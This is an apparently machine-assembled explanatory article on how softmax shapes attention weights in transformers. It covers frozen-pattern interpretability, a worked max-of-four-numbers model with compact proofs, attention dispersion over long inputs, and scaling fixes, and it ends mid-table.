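# What softmax normalization computes in transformer attention heads

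## How softmax turns scores into attention, and what a frozen pattern leaves out

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one, with larger numbers getting larger shares. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, use softmax inside components called attention heads. An attention head copies information from one place in a text to another, and softmax sets how much each earlier word contributes to the copy.

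Mechanistic interpretability researchers use a trained network's parameters and internal activity to try to work out what algorithm it runs. They often record the attention weights that softmax produces on one run of a model, then treat those weights as constants. This makes the mathematics far easier, but the resulting explanation leaves out softmax and whatever it computed to produce the weights.

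### Inside an attention head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next token from the ones so far. At every token position it holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

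Most transformers alternate attention layers, which carry information between positions, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel and separately add their results to the residual stream. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes a model with main vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers.

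Take one head and one destination token, the token whose residual stream the head will update. In a model that reads left to right, its source tokens are itself and everything before it. The head multiplies the destination's vector by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q$. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ of each source token $j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j$, and by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value, $v_j$. The query and the keys settle where the head attends, and the values are what it passes on. The attention score of source token $j$ is

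$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in the query. The dot product on top is large when query and key point the same way. The division below keeps scores at a similar size whatever the length of the vectors: for independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the raw dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large raw scores would push softmax into a region where it barely responds to small changes, which would slow learning.

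Softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The softmax denominator is a sum over all the source tokens. Tokens after the destination get a score of minus infinity, so their weight is zero. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the destination's residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices act in two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the head only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends by scoring each pair of destination and source vectors. $W_V$ and $W_O$ also act only as a product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere.

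A source token's score depends on its own vector and the destination token's vector, while its value depends only on its own vector. Within the head, source tokens can therefore affect one another's influence only through the softmax denominator, which sums the exponentials of all the scores.

### Four properties of the weights

Suppose a head has three source tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and the denominator is their sum, 11.11. Dividing gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

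**Adding the same constant to every score does not change the attention weights.** It multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels between the numerator and denominator. In *What Is the Softmax Function?*, Higham (2021) calculates the softmax of −1, 0 and 1 and gets the same three shares as above, because those numbers are 0, 1 and 2 with one subtracted from each. Software routinely uses this property, subtracting the largest score from every score so that the exponentials do not overflow. It also means that a score is high or low only relative to the scores it is normalized with. Scoring every token at −100 cannot indicate that nothing in the text is relevant, because the weights still sum to one.

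**The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores.** The denominator cancels here too:

$$\frac{w_j}{w_k} = e^{s_j - s_k}$$

A's weight is $e^1$, or about 2.72, times B's weight, whatever the score of C. Another of Higham's examples raises the largest number from 1 to 10 and leaves the others at −1 and 0. The two smaller shares fall from 0.090 and 0.245 to about 0.000017 and 0.000045, but the second is still 2.72 times the first. Raising a third token's score therefore reduces the weights of the other two by the same factor.

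**Removing a token of weight $a$ multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-a)$**, because the denominator shrinks by a fraction $a$ while the other exponentials stay the same. Removing C, whose weight was 0.090, multiplies the weights of A and B by 1.10, to 0.731 and 0.269. Removing A, which held two thirds of the attention, roughly triples the weights of B and C, to 0.731 and 0.269.

The same bookkeeping shows how one token fares against all the rest together. If $R$ is the sum of the other tokens' exponentials, then

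$$w_j = \frac{1}{1 + R\,e^{-s_j}}$$

which traces an S-shaped curve as $s_j$ rises and passes one half where $s_j = \ln R$. The competition therefore sets a threshold. For token A it lies at $\ln 3.72$, about 1.31, and A's score of 2 clears it. More competitors, or stronger ones, would push the threshold up without any change to A.

**Multiplying all the scores by a larger number moves the head from averaging toward choosing one token.** Multiplying by 0 makes the scores equal, so each of the three tokens gets a third of the weight. Equal scores give uniform averaging, in which the head outputs the plain mean of the values. At 0.1 the weights are 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301, and at 5 they are 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. As the multiplier grows without limit, all the weight goes to the token with the highest score, or divides equally among tokens that tie for it. A softmax sharp enough to put most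 of its weight on the top scorer is called a soft argmax, after "argmax", the position of the largest entry in a list. Some works, including *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024), instead use a temperature, which divides the scores, so a low temperature means a sharp head.

Trained models use both ends of this range. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) trained language models with 38 million parameters, then multiplied all the parameters by a large constant, which drives every head to its limiting behaviour. They counted how many positions each head attended to. The counts fell into two clusters, one at a single position and the other around 41, roughly the average number of positions a head could attend to in their 83-token sequences. The multiplication exaggerates the split but does not seem to have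 created it, because the models' internal vectors pointed in almost exactly the same directions before and after. In the better of the two model designs, a few heads fell between the clusters, and Merrill and colleagues left their function to later work.

Those models had come close to the limit through ordinary training, in which parameters tend to grow, making the scores larger. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that a standard head can become sharp only by increasing the size of its parameters.

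### The freezing trick

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to read a transformer's algorithm directly from its parameters. They started with models that had at most two layers and no MLPs. Softmax was the main obstacle because it kept them from simply multiplying the matrices together.

They got around this with a thought experiment that runs the model twice. The first run processes a text normally and stores every head's attention weights. The second run processes the same text but skips the QK circuits and softmax, and instead uses the stored weights, called a frozen attention pattern. Each head then multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results. In an attention-only model, so does everything else except the rescaling step before each layer. If we ignore that step, the model's logits, which are the numbers it assigns to each candidate for the next token, become a linear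 function of the input tokens, so the contributions of different tokens add, and doubling one of them doubles its effect.

For a one-layer model the logits at a given position then split into separate terms:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,x + \sum_h \sum_j w_j^h \; W_U W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$$

Here $x$ is the starting vector of the destination token, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a residual stream into logits, and $h$ runs over the heads. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction, and each other term is what one source token contributes through one head. An analyst can multiply out the OV matrices once and tabulate how attending to each token in the vocabulary shifts the odds of every possible next token, for each head.

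The tables suggested that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability that the same token would come next. Elhage and colleagues based this count on a summary statistic they considered imperfect. The tables also revealed mistakes in the model's predictions. If a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit can only direct the head's attention from "in" or "at" back to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the probability of both endings. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind.

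The team also used frozen attention patterns in experiments on two-layer models. They saved the patterns, forced them on later runs, and replaced the heads' outputs with saved values or zeros. This let them measure how much the model depended on information that passed through the value side of two heads in sequence. The model depended on it very little, so they could ignore those paths.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, later applied the idea to complete modern models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, by freezing the rescaling steps and the nonlinear parts of the MLPs along with the attention patterns. Multiplying the input by the resulting matrices reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one part in a million. Golden notes that the agreement fails even for inputs close to the one that supplied the frozen values, and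 that the matrices must be recomputed for every text. A frozen model can therefore match the original almost perfectly on the recorded run and still mispredict what would happen if anything changed, which is usually what an analyst wants to know.

Freezing is still common in 2026, particularly in tools that draw attribution graphs (diagrams of which internal features contributed to an output). *ADAG* (2026) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) both treat attention as constant when they trace a language model. *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same for an image generator and acknowledges that its graphs show where information flows through attention but "not why the model attends where it does".

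### What the frozen head leaves out

The three-token head illustrates this loss. Suppose the head's output matters only for one logit, and the values of A, B and C along that logit's direction are 10, 4 and 0. With weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the head writes 7.63. An analysis that freezes the attention pattern attributes 6.65 of this to A, 0.98 to B and nothing to C.

Suppose an earlier component writes to C's residual stream in a direction that the key matrix reads and the value matrix ignores. C's score rises from 0 to 2, but its value stays at 0. The frozen head still predicts 7.63, because its weights are fixed and the values haven't changed. In the real head, C's score now equals A's, so the weights become 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. The output drops by more than a third, to 4.84, even though C contributes zero to it.

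| Change to the head | True weights of A, B, C | Frozen prediction | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 7.63 | 7.63 |
| Add 5 to every score | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 7.63 | 7.63 |
| Raise C's score from 0 to 2 | 0.422, 0.155, 0.422 | 7.63 | 4.84 |
| Remove C | 0.731, 0.269, none | 7.63 | 8.39 |
| Remove A | none, 0.731, 0.269 | 0.98 | 2.92 |
| Multiply every score by 5 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 7.63 | 9.96 |

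Removing C raises the output to 8.39, so C was lowering the output even before its score increased. Freezing the pattern causes an error in the opposite direction when A is removed. The frozen calculation gives a drop to 0.98, but the true output is 2.92 because much of A's attention shifts to B. An experimenter who removed A from a frozen model would overestimate how much the head depends on A.

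Calculus gives the general rule for small changes. Writing $o$ for the head's output, the effect of nudging one score is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = w_j\,(v_j - o)$$

Raising a token's score moves the output towards that token's value, at a rate equal to the token's current weight times the difference between its value and the current output. For token C, the rate is 0.090 × (0 − 7.63), or −0.69 per unit of score. Freezing the attention pattern sets all these rates to zero.

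Restoring these rates helps, but they are reliable only for small changes. At −0.69 per unit, a two-unit change would lower the output by 1.37, but the output actually fell by 2.79, because C's score has more effect as C's weight grows. The rates also approach zero in very sharp heads. When one token holds nearly all the weight, the output is already close to that token's value and every other token's weight is near zero, so a small change to any score has little effect. Elhage and colleagues warned that, in such heads, a gradient-based method will assign little importance to that token's key, even though the match between query and key is why the head attended to it.

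A frozen pattern leaves out both where the scores came from and how softmax turned them into weights, and recovering one does not recover the other. The scores are easier to explain, since each is a product of two vectors and splits into a sum of contributions from earlier components. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split them this way in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and list as a limitation that the pattern itself "involves competition between the attention scores at multiple context positions". Explaining why A scored 2 does not explain why A received 0.665 of the attention, which also depends on the scores of B and C.

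*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracing method that accounts for how tokens compete for attention. For a head that attends to a particular token, the method ranks each upstream contribution by its effect on the actual attention weight. It then removes contributions in that order, recomputing the softmax over all the source tokens each time, until the weight falls below a set threshold. A contribution that raised every score equally would count as having no effect, however large it was. An earlier version of the method used a linear stand-in for softmax. On a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, the new version cut the average traced circuit from 205 components to 85 in GPT-2 small, and from 688 to 87 in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues attribute many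 of the discarded components to the linear stand-in, but they also changed how the method defines a contribution, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

Some heads lose little when their patterns are frozen. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, looked for heads whose patterns varied little between texts and, halfway through training, replaced those patterns with fixed averages. Doing this to a quarter of the heads in a model of 124 million parameters raised perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by only 0.77%. These were the heads most likely to tolerate freezing, and the rest of the network had the second half of training to adapt, so the result does not show that any head can be frozen in a finished model. It does suggest that many heads use softmax to compute patterns that depend little on the particular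 text.

Researchers have found other heads in which softmax picks out the largest of several numbers, makes candidate answers compete, or suppresses one token by favouring another. Some heads count by averaging over many tokens, and some respond only once a score passes a threshold that depends on the other tokens. Many heads also direct unneeded attention to a default position, often the first token of the text.

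## Finding the largest of four numbers: a one-layer transformer taken apart

The simplest of these jobs is finding the largest of several numbers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to do this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. Every number is a separate token, so a model has to learn the numbers' order from examples. Training used 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible lists.

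Each model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP or rescaling step. Its only nonlinear operations are softmax and the final choice of the highest logit.

### Scoring by size, then copying

Gross and colleagues multiplied out the QK circuit to get a table of attention scores, with a row for each possible final token (the destination) and a column for each source token. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a table into a sum of simple patterns ranked by strength. The first pattern was about 620 times stronger than the second. Its rows are nearly identical, and within each row the score rises with the source number. The head therefore scores each number by its size, almost regardless of which number comes last.

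The attention score rises by 1.236 on average when a number increases by one, so each number gets about 3.44 times the weight of a number one smaller. The order of the list hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

The OV circuit gives a second table, which lists how attending to each number shifts the logit of each possible answer. The diagonal entries are the largest, exceeding the others by 21.7 on average, so attending to 45 mainly raises the logit for 45. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of lists consist entirely of such numbers. The direct path from the final token to the logits contributes little.

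Gross and colleagues worked out this algorithm by closely inspecting one model, then confirmed that the same measurements varied little across all 151 models.

### Copies of a rival pool their weight

Take the list 45, 44, 44, 44. The 45 outscores each 44 by 1.236, so its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-1.236}} \approx 0.53$$

Each 44 gets only about 0.16, but all three raise the same logit, and together they hold 0.47. If copying is equally strong for every number, the model answers 45, by a margin of about 0.07 of the total attention. With the average copying strength of 21.7, that is a lead of about 1.5 logits, compared with 21.7 if the head attended only to the 45. (The list 5, 4, 4, 4 gives the same weights, since only differences in score matter, but those numbers are too small for the models to copy reliably.)

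The table shows the same arithmetic for other lists. The last two are too long for the trained models, which accept exactly four numbers, but they illustrate what a head with the same scores would do.

| List | Weight on 45 | Total weight on the runner-up | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 44, 43, 42 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 45 |
| 45, 43, 43, 43 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 45 |
| 45, 44, 44, 44 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 45 |
| 45 and four 44s | 0.46 | 0.54 | 44 |
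| 45 and ten 44s | 0.26 | 0.74 | 44 |

The head compares the summed weight of each distinct number, so a smaller number can beat the maximum if it is repeated enough. Repeating a number $n$ times has the same effect as adding $\ln(n)/1.236$ to it. Three copies of 44 count as much as a single 44.89 and lose to 45, while ten copies count as much as 45.86 and win. The weights of different numbers do not add together in this way, because each number raises a different logit. In a list without repeats, the largest number gets at least 0.71 of the weight.

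With four numbers, the runner-up can appear at most three times, so a slope above $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, is enough for the right answer every time if copying is perfect. The trained slope of 1.236 is only slightly higher, but this is weak evidence that training stopped once the slope was steep enough. Only 252 of the 16.8 million lists consist of a number and three copies of the one just below it, so training would have included about six of them, and they probably had little influence on the slope.

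### What a frozen pattern would miss

Suppose an analyst records the attention weights on the input 45, 44, 44, 44 and freezes them. The head gives 0.53 of its weight to the first position and about 0.16 to each of the others, and its OV circuit copies the token at each position. The analyst would correctly report that most of the support for 45 came from copying the first token, but would miss the comparison that gave that token the most weight, because freezing replaces it with four constants.

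If the second number changes to 46, the real head gives it 0.69 of the weight, the weight on the 45 drops to 0.20, and the answer becomes 46. The frozen head still gives 0.53 to the 45 and about 0.16 to the 46, so it answers 45. Freezing makes the head mostly copy the first number instead of finding the largest, so it also fails on the reordered list 44, 45, 44, 44, where it answers 44.

Gross and colleagues encountered a formal version of this problem when they tried to prove how accurate their models were. Suppose a proof uses the copying behaviour but assumes only that the attention weights are positive and sum to one. In the worst case, the largest number gets almost no weight, so the proof can guarantee only 0% accuracy.

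### Turning the explanation into a proof

Each of their theorems states that a particular model's accuracy, averaged over all possible lists, is at least some number. Its proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this design, and a record of that calculation for the particular model. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

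The longest proof simply runs the model on every list. It needs no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy. The shorter proofs check fewer cases and assume the worst about everything they leave out. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
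| Cubic | The worst lists repeat a single rival | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Scores also rise with size, so distant rivals can share one worst case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Low-rank scores | The score table is also close to a single pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Quadratic scores | The same, with a cheaper bound on the remaining error | 2 million | 31.6% |

The operation counts are rounded to powers of two, and the guarantees are averages over the 151 models. The names describe how the number of operations grows with the size of the model and its vocabulary. In large models, the low-rank proof needs fewer operations to handle the scores than the sub-cubic one, but at this size it takes more operations.

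The cubic proof saves most of the work by narrowing down which lists could be worst for the model. Suppose a list contains two different losing numbers, $x$ and $y$. Gross and colleagues proved that if replacing $y$ with a second $x$ helps a given wrong answer, then replacing $x$ with a second $y$ hurts it, and vice versa. A mixed list is therefore never harder for the model than the harder of its two unmixed versions. Repeating the argument leaves only lists made up of the largest number, the final number (held fixed because it supplies the query) and copies of at most one other losing number. If the model answers all the relevant lists of this kind correctly, it also answers the mixed ones correctly.

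A rival number affects the result both through what it adds to the output and through the attention it draws from the other numbers. A rival that supports the wrong answer less can therefore do more damage if its score is high enough to draw weight away from the maximum. To find the most harmful rival, the cubic proof computes the softmax for every combination of largest number, final number and rival.

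This method scales well to longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained new models on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. The cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% respectively, and took under two minutes in each case. Brute force on lists of 20 would take about $10^{21}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

The cubic proof gives the best guarantee of the shortened proofs, but it uses little of the explanation. In particular, it doesn't rely on scores rising with the size of the number. The proofs that do use this pattern guarantee an accuracy of about 70% or less, even though the models are right more than 99.9% of the time. Gross and colleagues see such a shortfall as a sign that their understanding of the model is incomplete.

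### Why the scores were expensive to bound

Softmax is easy to evaluate on four known scores, but its output is harder to guarantee when the scores are known only approximately. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the difference between two scores multiplies the ratio of their weights by $e^{\varepsilon}$, and the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by only 1.236.

Near-ties were the first problem. To avoid checking every rival separately, the sub-cubic proofs group together all numbers that fall far enough below the maximum and assume the worst case for the group. In the model that Gross and colleagues inspected most closely, attending to the maximum typically put the right answer at least 7 logits ahead of every wrong one. In the worst case, a rival one unit below the maximum could shift that comparison by about 13 logits, enough to reverse the result. A rival three units below could shift it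 by 1.1 logits, and one four units below by 0.3. The proofs therefore needed precise information about close rivals, but including it would have taken too much computation, so they counted lists with a rival too close to the maximum as failures. These were about 6.9% of all lists for this model.

A larger loss came from the score table, which is the product of four matrices: the query and key matrices, and the token vectors on each side. Multiplying them out in full is one of the most computationally demanding steps in a proof. The shorter proofs keep the strongest patterns and bound the rest without computing it exactly. In the closely inspected model, the remainder changes the difference between two scores by at most about 0.33. The best low-compute method gave a bound of only about 1.0, which is most of the 1.236 score difference between neighbouring numbers. The method that needed the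 least computation gave a bound of about 17, as large as the score difference between numbers 14 apart.

The limits that take little compute to prove are so loose because they assume that the small errors in all four matrices combine in the worst possible way. The errors don't combine this way in the trained models, but Gross and colleagues could not find a short argument for why. They consider this the main obstacle to using such proofs on larger networks, and suspect that often no short explanation exists. They also failed to shorten the OV part, so even their most compact proofs multiply out the whole copying table.

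The results suggest that a more accurate explanation gives a better proof. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose score table was closer to a single pattern, but the relationship was loose. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation between models.

Gross and colleagues left open whether the approach can work for large models. Bollig writes in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) that researchers have so far done little work on the formal verification of transformers.

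### Getting the exact maximum

Bollig also constructs a head that computes the maximum exactly. It represents each number $z$ as the vector $(z, 0, 1)$, where the zero leaves room for a result. The three matrices are

$$W_Q = (0\;\;0\;\;1), \qquad W_K = W_V = (1\;\;0\;\;0)$$

The query is always 1, and the key and value are both the number $z$, so each number's score is the number itself. The trained models learned something very similar, with a query that barely varies, a key that grows with the number, and a value that identifies it.

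The construction replaces softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score. Its two versions treat ties differently. For scores of 3, 7, 4 and 7, leftmost-hard attention gives weights of 0, 1, 0 and 0, while average-hard attention gives 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. With either version, Bollig's head outputs the exact maximum, because every token that receives weight has the same value. For the input 45, 44, 44, 44, the head outputs 45, and adding more 44s does not change the output.

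With ordinary softmax, the same matrices would output 44.48, a weighted average that matches none of the numbers in the list. The trained models avoid this by giving each possible answer its own logit and outputting the answer with the highest one, so they can return exactly 45 even when 45 has only slightly more than half the weight.

Average-hard attention is the limit of softmax attention as the slope $s$ goes to infinity. At any finite $s$, more than $e^s$ copies of the number just below the maximum will together outweigh it. Some theoretical work, such as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), avoids this by allowing infinite parameters, so that softmax can put all its weight on the top score however long the input is. A trained model's parameters are finite, so enough copies will make any head of this kind give the wrong answer.

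## Why the maximum blurs as the list grows

In the four-number model, copies of a smaller number can together get more weight than the maximum. Longer lists cause a similar failure even without repeats, because every extra item adds to the softmax denominator. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković and colleagues measured how fast the weight on the maximum falls in a trained head as the list grows.

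### Trained on 16 items, tested on 16,384

Each item in their task has a priority, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and belongs to one of ten classes. The network must name the class of the item with the highest priority. It has a single attention head, with small MLPs before and after it. Training used sets of 5 to 16 items, and the tests used much larger sets drawn in the same way. The accuracies are averages over ten training runs:

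| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

Guessing would score 10%, so at 16,384 items the network has lost almost everything it learned.

Veličković and colleagues also plotted the head's attention weights for 32 sets at a time, doubling the number of items per set with each plot. With 16 items, the weight was concentrated on the maximum. As the sets grew, the weight spread to the next-largest items and eventually approached an even split. Attention weights in the first-layer heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, also flattened as the prompt asked for the largest number in longer lists.

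### How much weight the top token can keep

Suppose a head's scores never differ by more than $d$. The top token does best when every other token sits at the very bottom of the range, $d$ below it. With $n$ tokens its weight is then

$$w_{\text{top}} = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n - 1}$$

and any other arrangement gives it less. Since $n$ can grow and $e^d$ cannot, the weight must eventually shrink towards zero. This flattening is called dispersion. With $d = 10$, the top token can hold at most half the weight at about 22,000 tokens, and at most 2% at a million. Veličković and colleagues prove a slightly looser limit, $e^d/n$, along with a matching lower one, $e^{-d}/n$. Every weight in the head therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

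To measure $d$ in practice, they ran a source-code file of about 4,000 tokens through two Gemma models. The span between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. A head with a span of 5.69 cannot keep half its weight on one token beyond about 300 tokens. The widest spans were 14.78 and 32.74, and the second is enough for a text of any realistic length. These figures come from one file, so heads might reach wider spans on other texts.

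The limit describes the best case, and most heads will blur much sooner. If the scores fill a range of 10 evenly, the top token has less than half the weight once there are 16 tokens. Tokens that score close to the top one reduce its weight the most. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if $m$ other tokens score within $\Delta$ of the target, the target's weight is at most $1/(1 + m e^{-\Delta})$, however low the rest score.

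### The theorem and the models that escape it

Veličković and colleagues extend the argument from one head to a whole transformer. They assume that the input tokens come from a finite vocabulary, that the model consists only of continuous MLPs and softmax attention, and that the temperature is above zero. Then for any weight, however small, there is a text length at which no token gets more than that weight in any head that attends to the whole text.

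The proof follows the signal through the layers. A finite vocabulary has finitely many starting vectors, which fit inside a bounded region. A continuous MLP maps that region to another bounded region, and an attention head outputs a weighted average, which cannot leave the range of the vectors it averages. The queries and keys therefore stay bounded however long the text is, and so do the scores. (The priorities in the experiment can take infinitely many values, but they all lie between 0 and 1, which bounds the scores in the same way.)

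Dispersion eventually causes wrong answers. As more copies of a smaller item are added to a list with one large item, the weight on the large item becomes too small for the computer's number format to register. The network's output is then the same as for a list containing only the smaller item, so the network must get one of the two lists wrong. The theorem does not give the length at which this happens, and for a head with a wide span it could be far longer than any practical text.

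Several designs avoid the theorem by breaking one of its assumptions. Some heads attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens, so $n$ stops growing. Others keep only the highest-scoring tokens or blocks. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that two such methods, NSA and InfLLMv2, do not disperse when they attend to their selected tokens, although a softmax used during selection can still disperse.

Another option is to subtract from each score a penalty that grows with distance, as ALiBi does. The scores then have no lower limit, and distant tokens add almost nothing to the denominator. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) trained small softmax models to name the token two places back, using texts of up to 64 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, a model with no position information scored 9.7%, while one with ALiBi on half its heads scored 100%.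 However, a distance penalty doesn't help find a maximum, because the maximum may be far away.

### When the wrong item scores highest

Besides dispersion, the head may miss the maximum because it gives the highest score to the wrong item. Sharpening the weights then puts even more weight on that item.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, separated the two failures by retraining the max-retrieval network 20 times and then giving all the weight to whichever item scored highest. This removes dispersion completely, but the networks were still right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. The networks' scores rose with priority, but each class had its own small offset, worth between 2 and 6 thousandths of the priority range. In a set of 16, neighbouring priorities are about 0.06 apart on average, so the offsets rarely matter. Among 4,096 items the average gap is about 0.0002, so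 class often determines which item scores highest. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy to within half a percentage point.

Mohsenvand's networks did worse than the published ones by up to 18.5 points, so the 36.3% is not directly comparable to the original 22.6%. But Veličković and colleagues had noticed the same kind of error and gave it as a reason not to set the temperature to zero.

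A second network of Mohsenvand's isolates the effect of dispersion. It compares priorities directly and counts how many other items rank above each one, so the maximum has a count of zero. With a soft count, in which every other item contributes a little, accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. With the same parameters and exact counts, accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size up to 16,384 items. The network had therefore learned the right comparisons, and the errors came from the soft count.

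### Lowering the temperature when attention spreads

The repair proposed by Veličković and colleagues, adaptive temperature, sharpens a head when its attention is spread out. The head computes its weights as usual and measures their entropy $H$, which is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. It then divides the scores by

$$\theta = \frac{1}{-1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4}$$

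and applies softmax again, unless $\theta$ comes out above 1, in which case it leaves the scores alone. An entropy of 2, equivalent to an even split among about seven tokens, gives a $\theta$ of 0.48, which roughly doubles the scores. The formula is a curve fitted to examples in which the maximum had not received the highest score. For each example, the team found the temperature that gave the maximum the most weight.

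Applying the formula to the trained network without further training raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 22.6% to 24.9% at 4,096. No list size gained more than 3.9 points. The formula never multiplies the scores by more than about two and a half, so the theorem still applies. Veličković and colleagues themselves call the method ad hoc.

They also tried it in Gemma 2B, on thirty textbook algorithms written as text. Changing the temperature only at test time did not work well, because a number in these texts often spans several tokens and a head should not narrow its attention to just one. When they also used the formula during fine-tuning, the model improved on nearly all thirty algorithms. The exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort, whose texts run well beyond the lengths used to fit the curve.

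### Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the length

A more widely used repair makes the scores grow with the text. With $n$ tokens and a learned constant $c$, the weights become

$$w_j = \frac{e^{c\,s_j \ln n}}{\sum_k e^{c\,s_k \ln n}} = \frac{n^{c\,s_j}}{\sum_k n^{c\,s_k}}$$

If the top token leads every rival by at least $\Delta$, its weight is at least $1/(1 + (n-1)\,n^{-c\Delta})$. This bound approaches 1 as the text grows if $\Delta > 1/c$. The required lead is constant, whereas under ordinary softmax it grows with $\ln n$. For example, a token that leads 22,000 others by 5 gets less than 1% of the weight under ordinary softmax, and more than 99.9% with this scaling and $c = 0.43$.

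*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed a version without the learned constant. This version improved translation when the model was trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, but made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths.

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, arrived at the logarithm by experiment. A language model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for each text length up to 1,024, and the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. Nakanishi then trained models with the formula above and tested them on recalling a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. They remained fairly accurate at about 10 times the training length, while the ordinary model failed beyond short texts. Part of this difference may come from a change Nakanishi made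 to the models' position encoding before testing, without retraining them, which hurt the ordinary model even on short texts. Switching to the new formula after training, or for the last eighth of it, gave only part of the benefit.

The logarithm does not suit every head. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, find in a simplified model that $\ln n$ is the critical rate, and use this to justify the scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending context. Too little scaling makes all the tokens' vectors collapse to one direction, and too much stops tokens from exchanging information. But *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) gets good results at 16 times the training length with a multiplier that grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse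 Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement: the right rate depends on how many rivals lie close to the maximum.

Max retrieval is especially hard by this measure. The priorities fill a fixed range, so the gap between the top two shrinks roughly as $1/n$. To keep most of the weight on the top item, the multiplier would have to grow in proportion to $n$, which is much faster than logarithmic growth.

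Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tested the repair at much greater length. They trained a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that answers a question. Training used 256 documents at a time, and the tests used up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the first answer was correct, on two standard sets of questions:

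| Method | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
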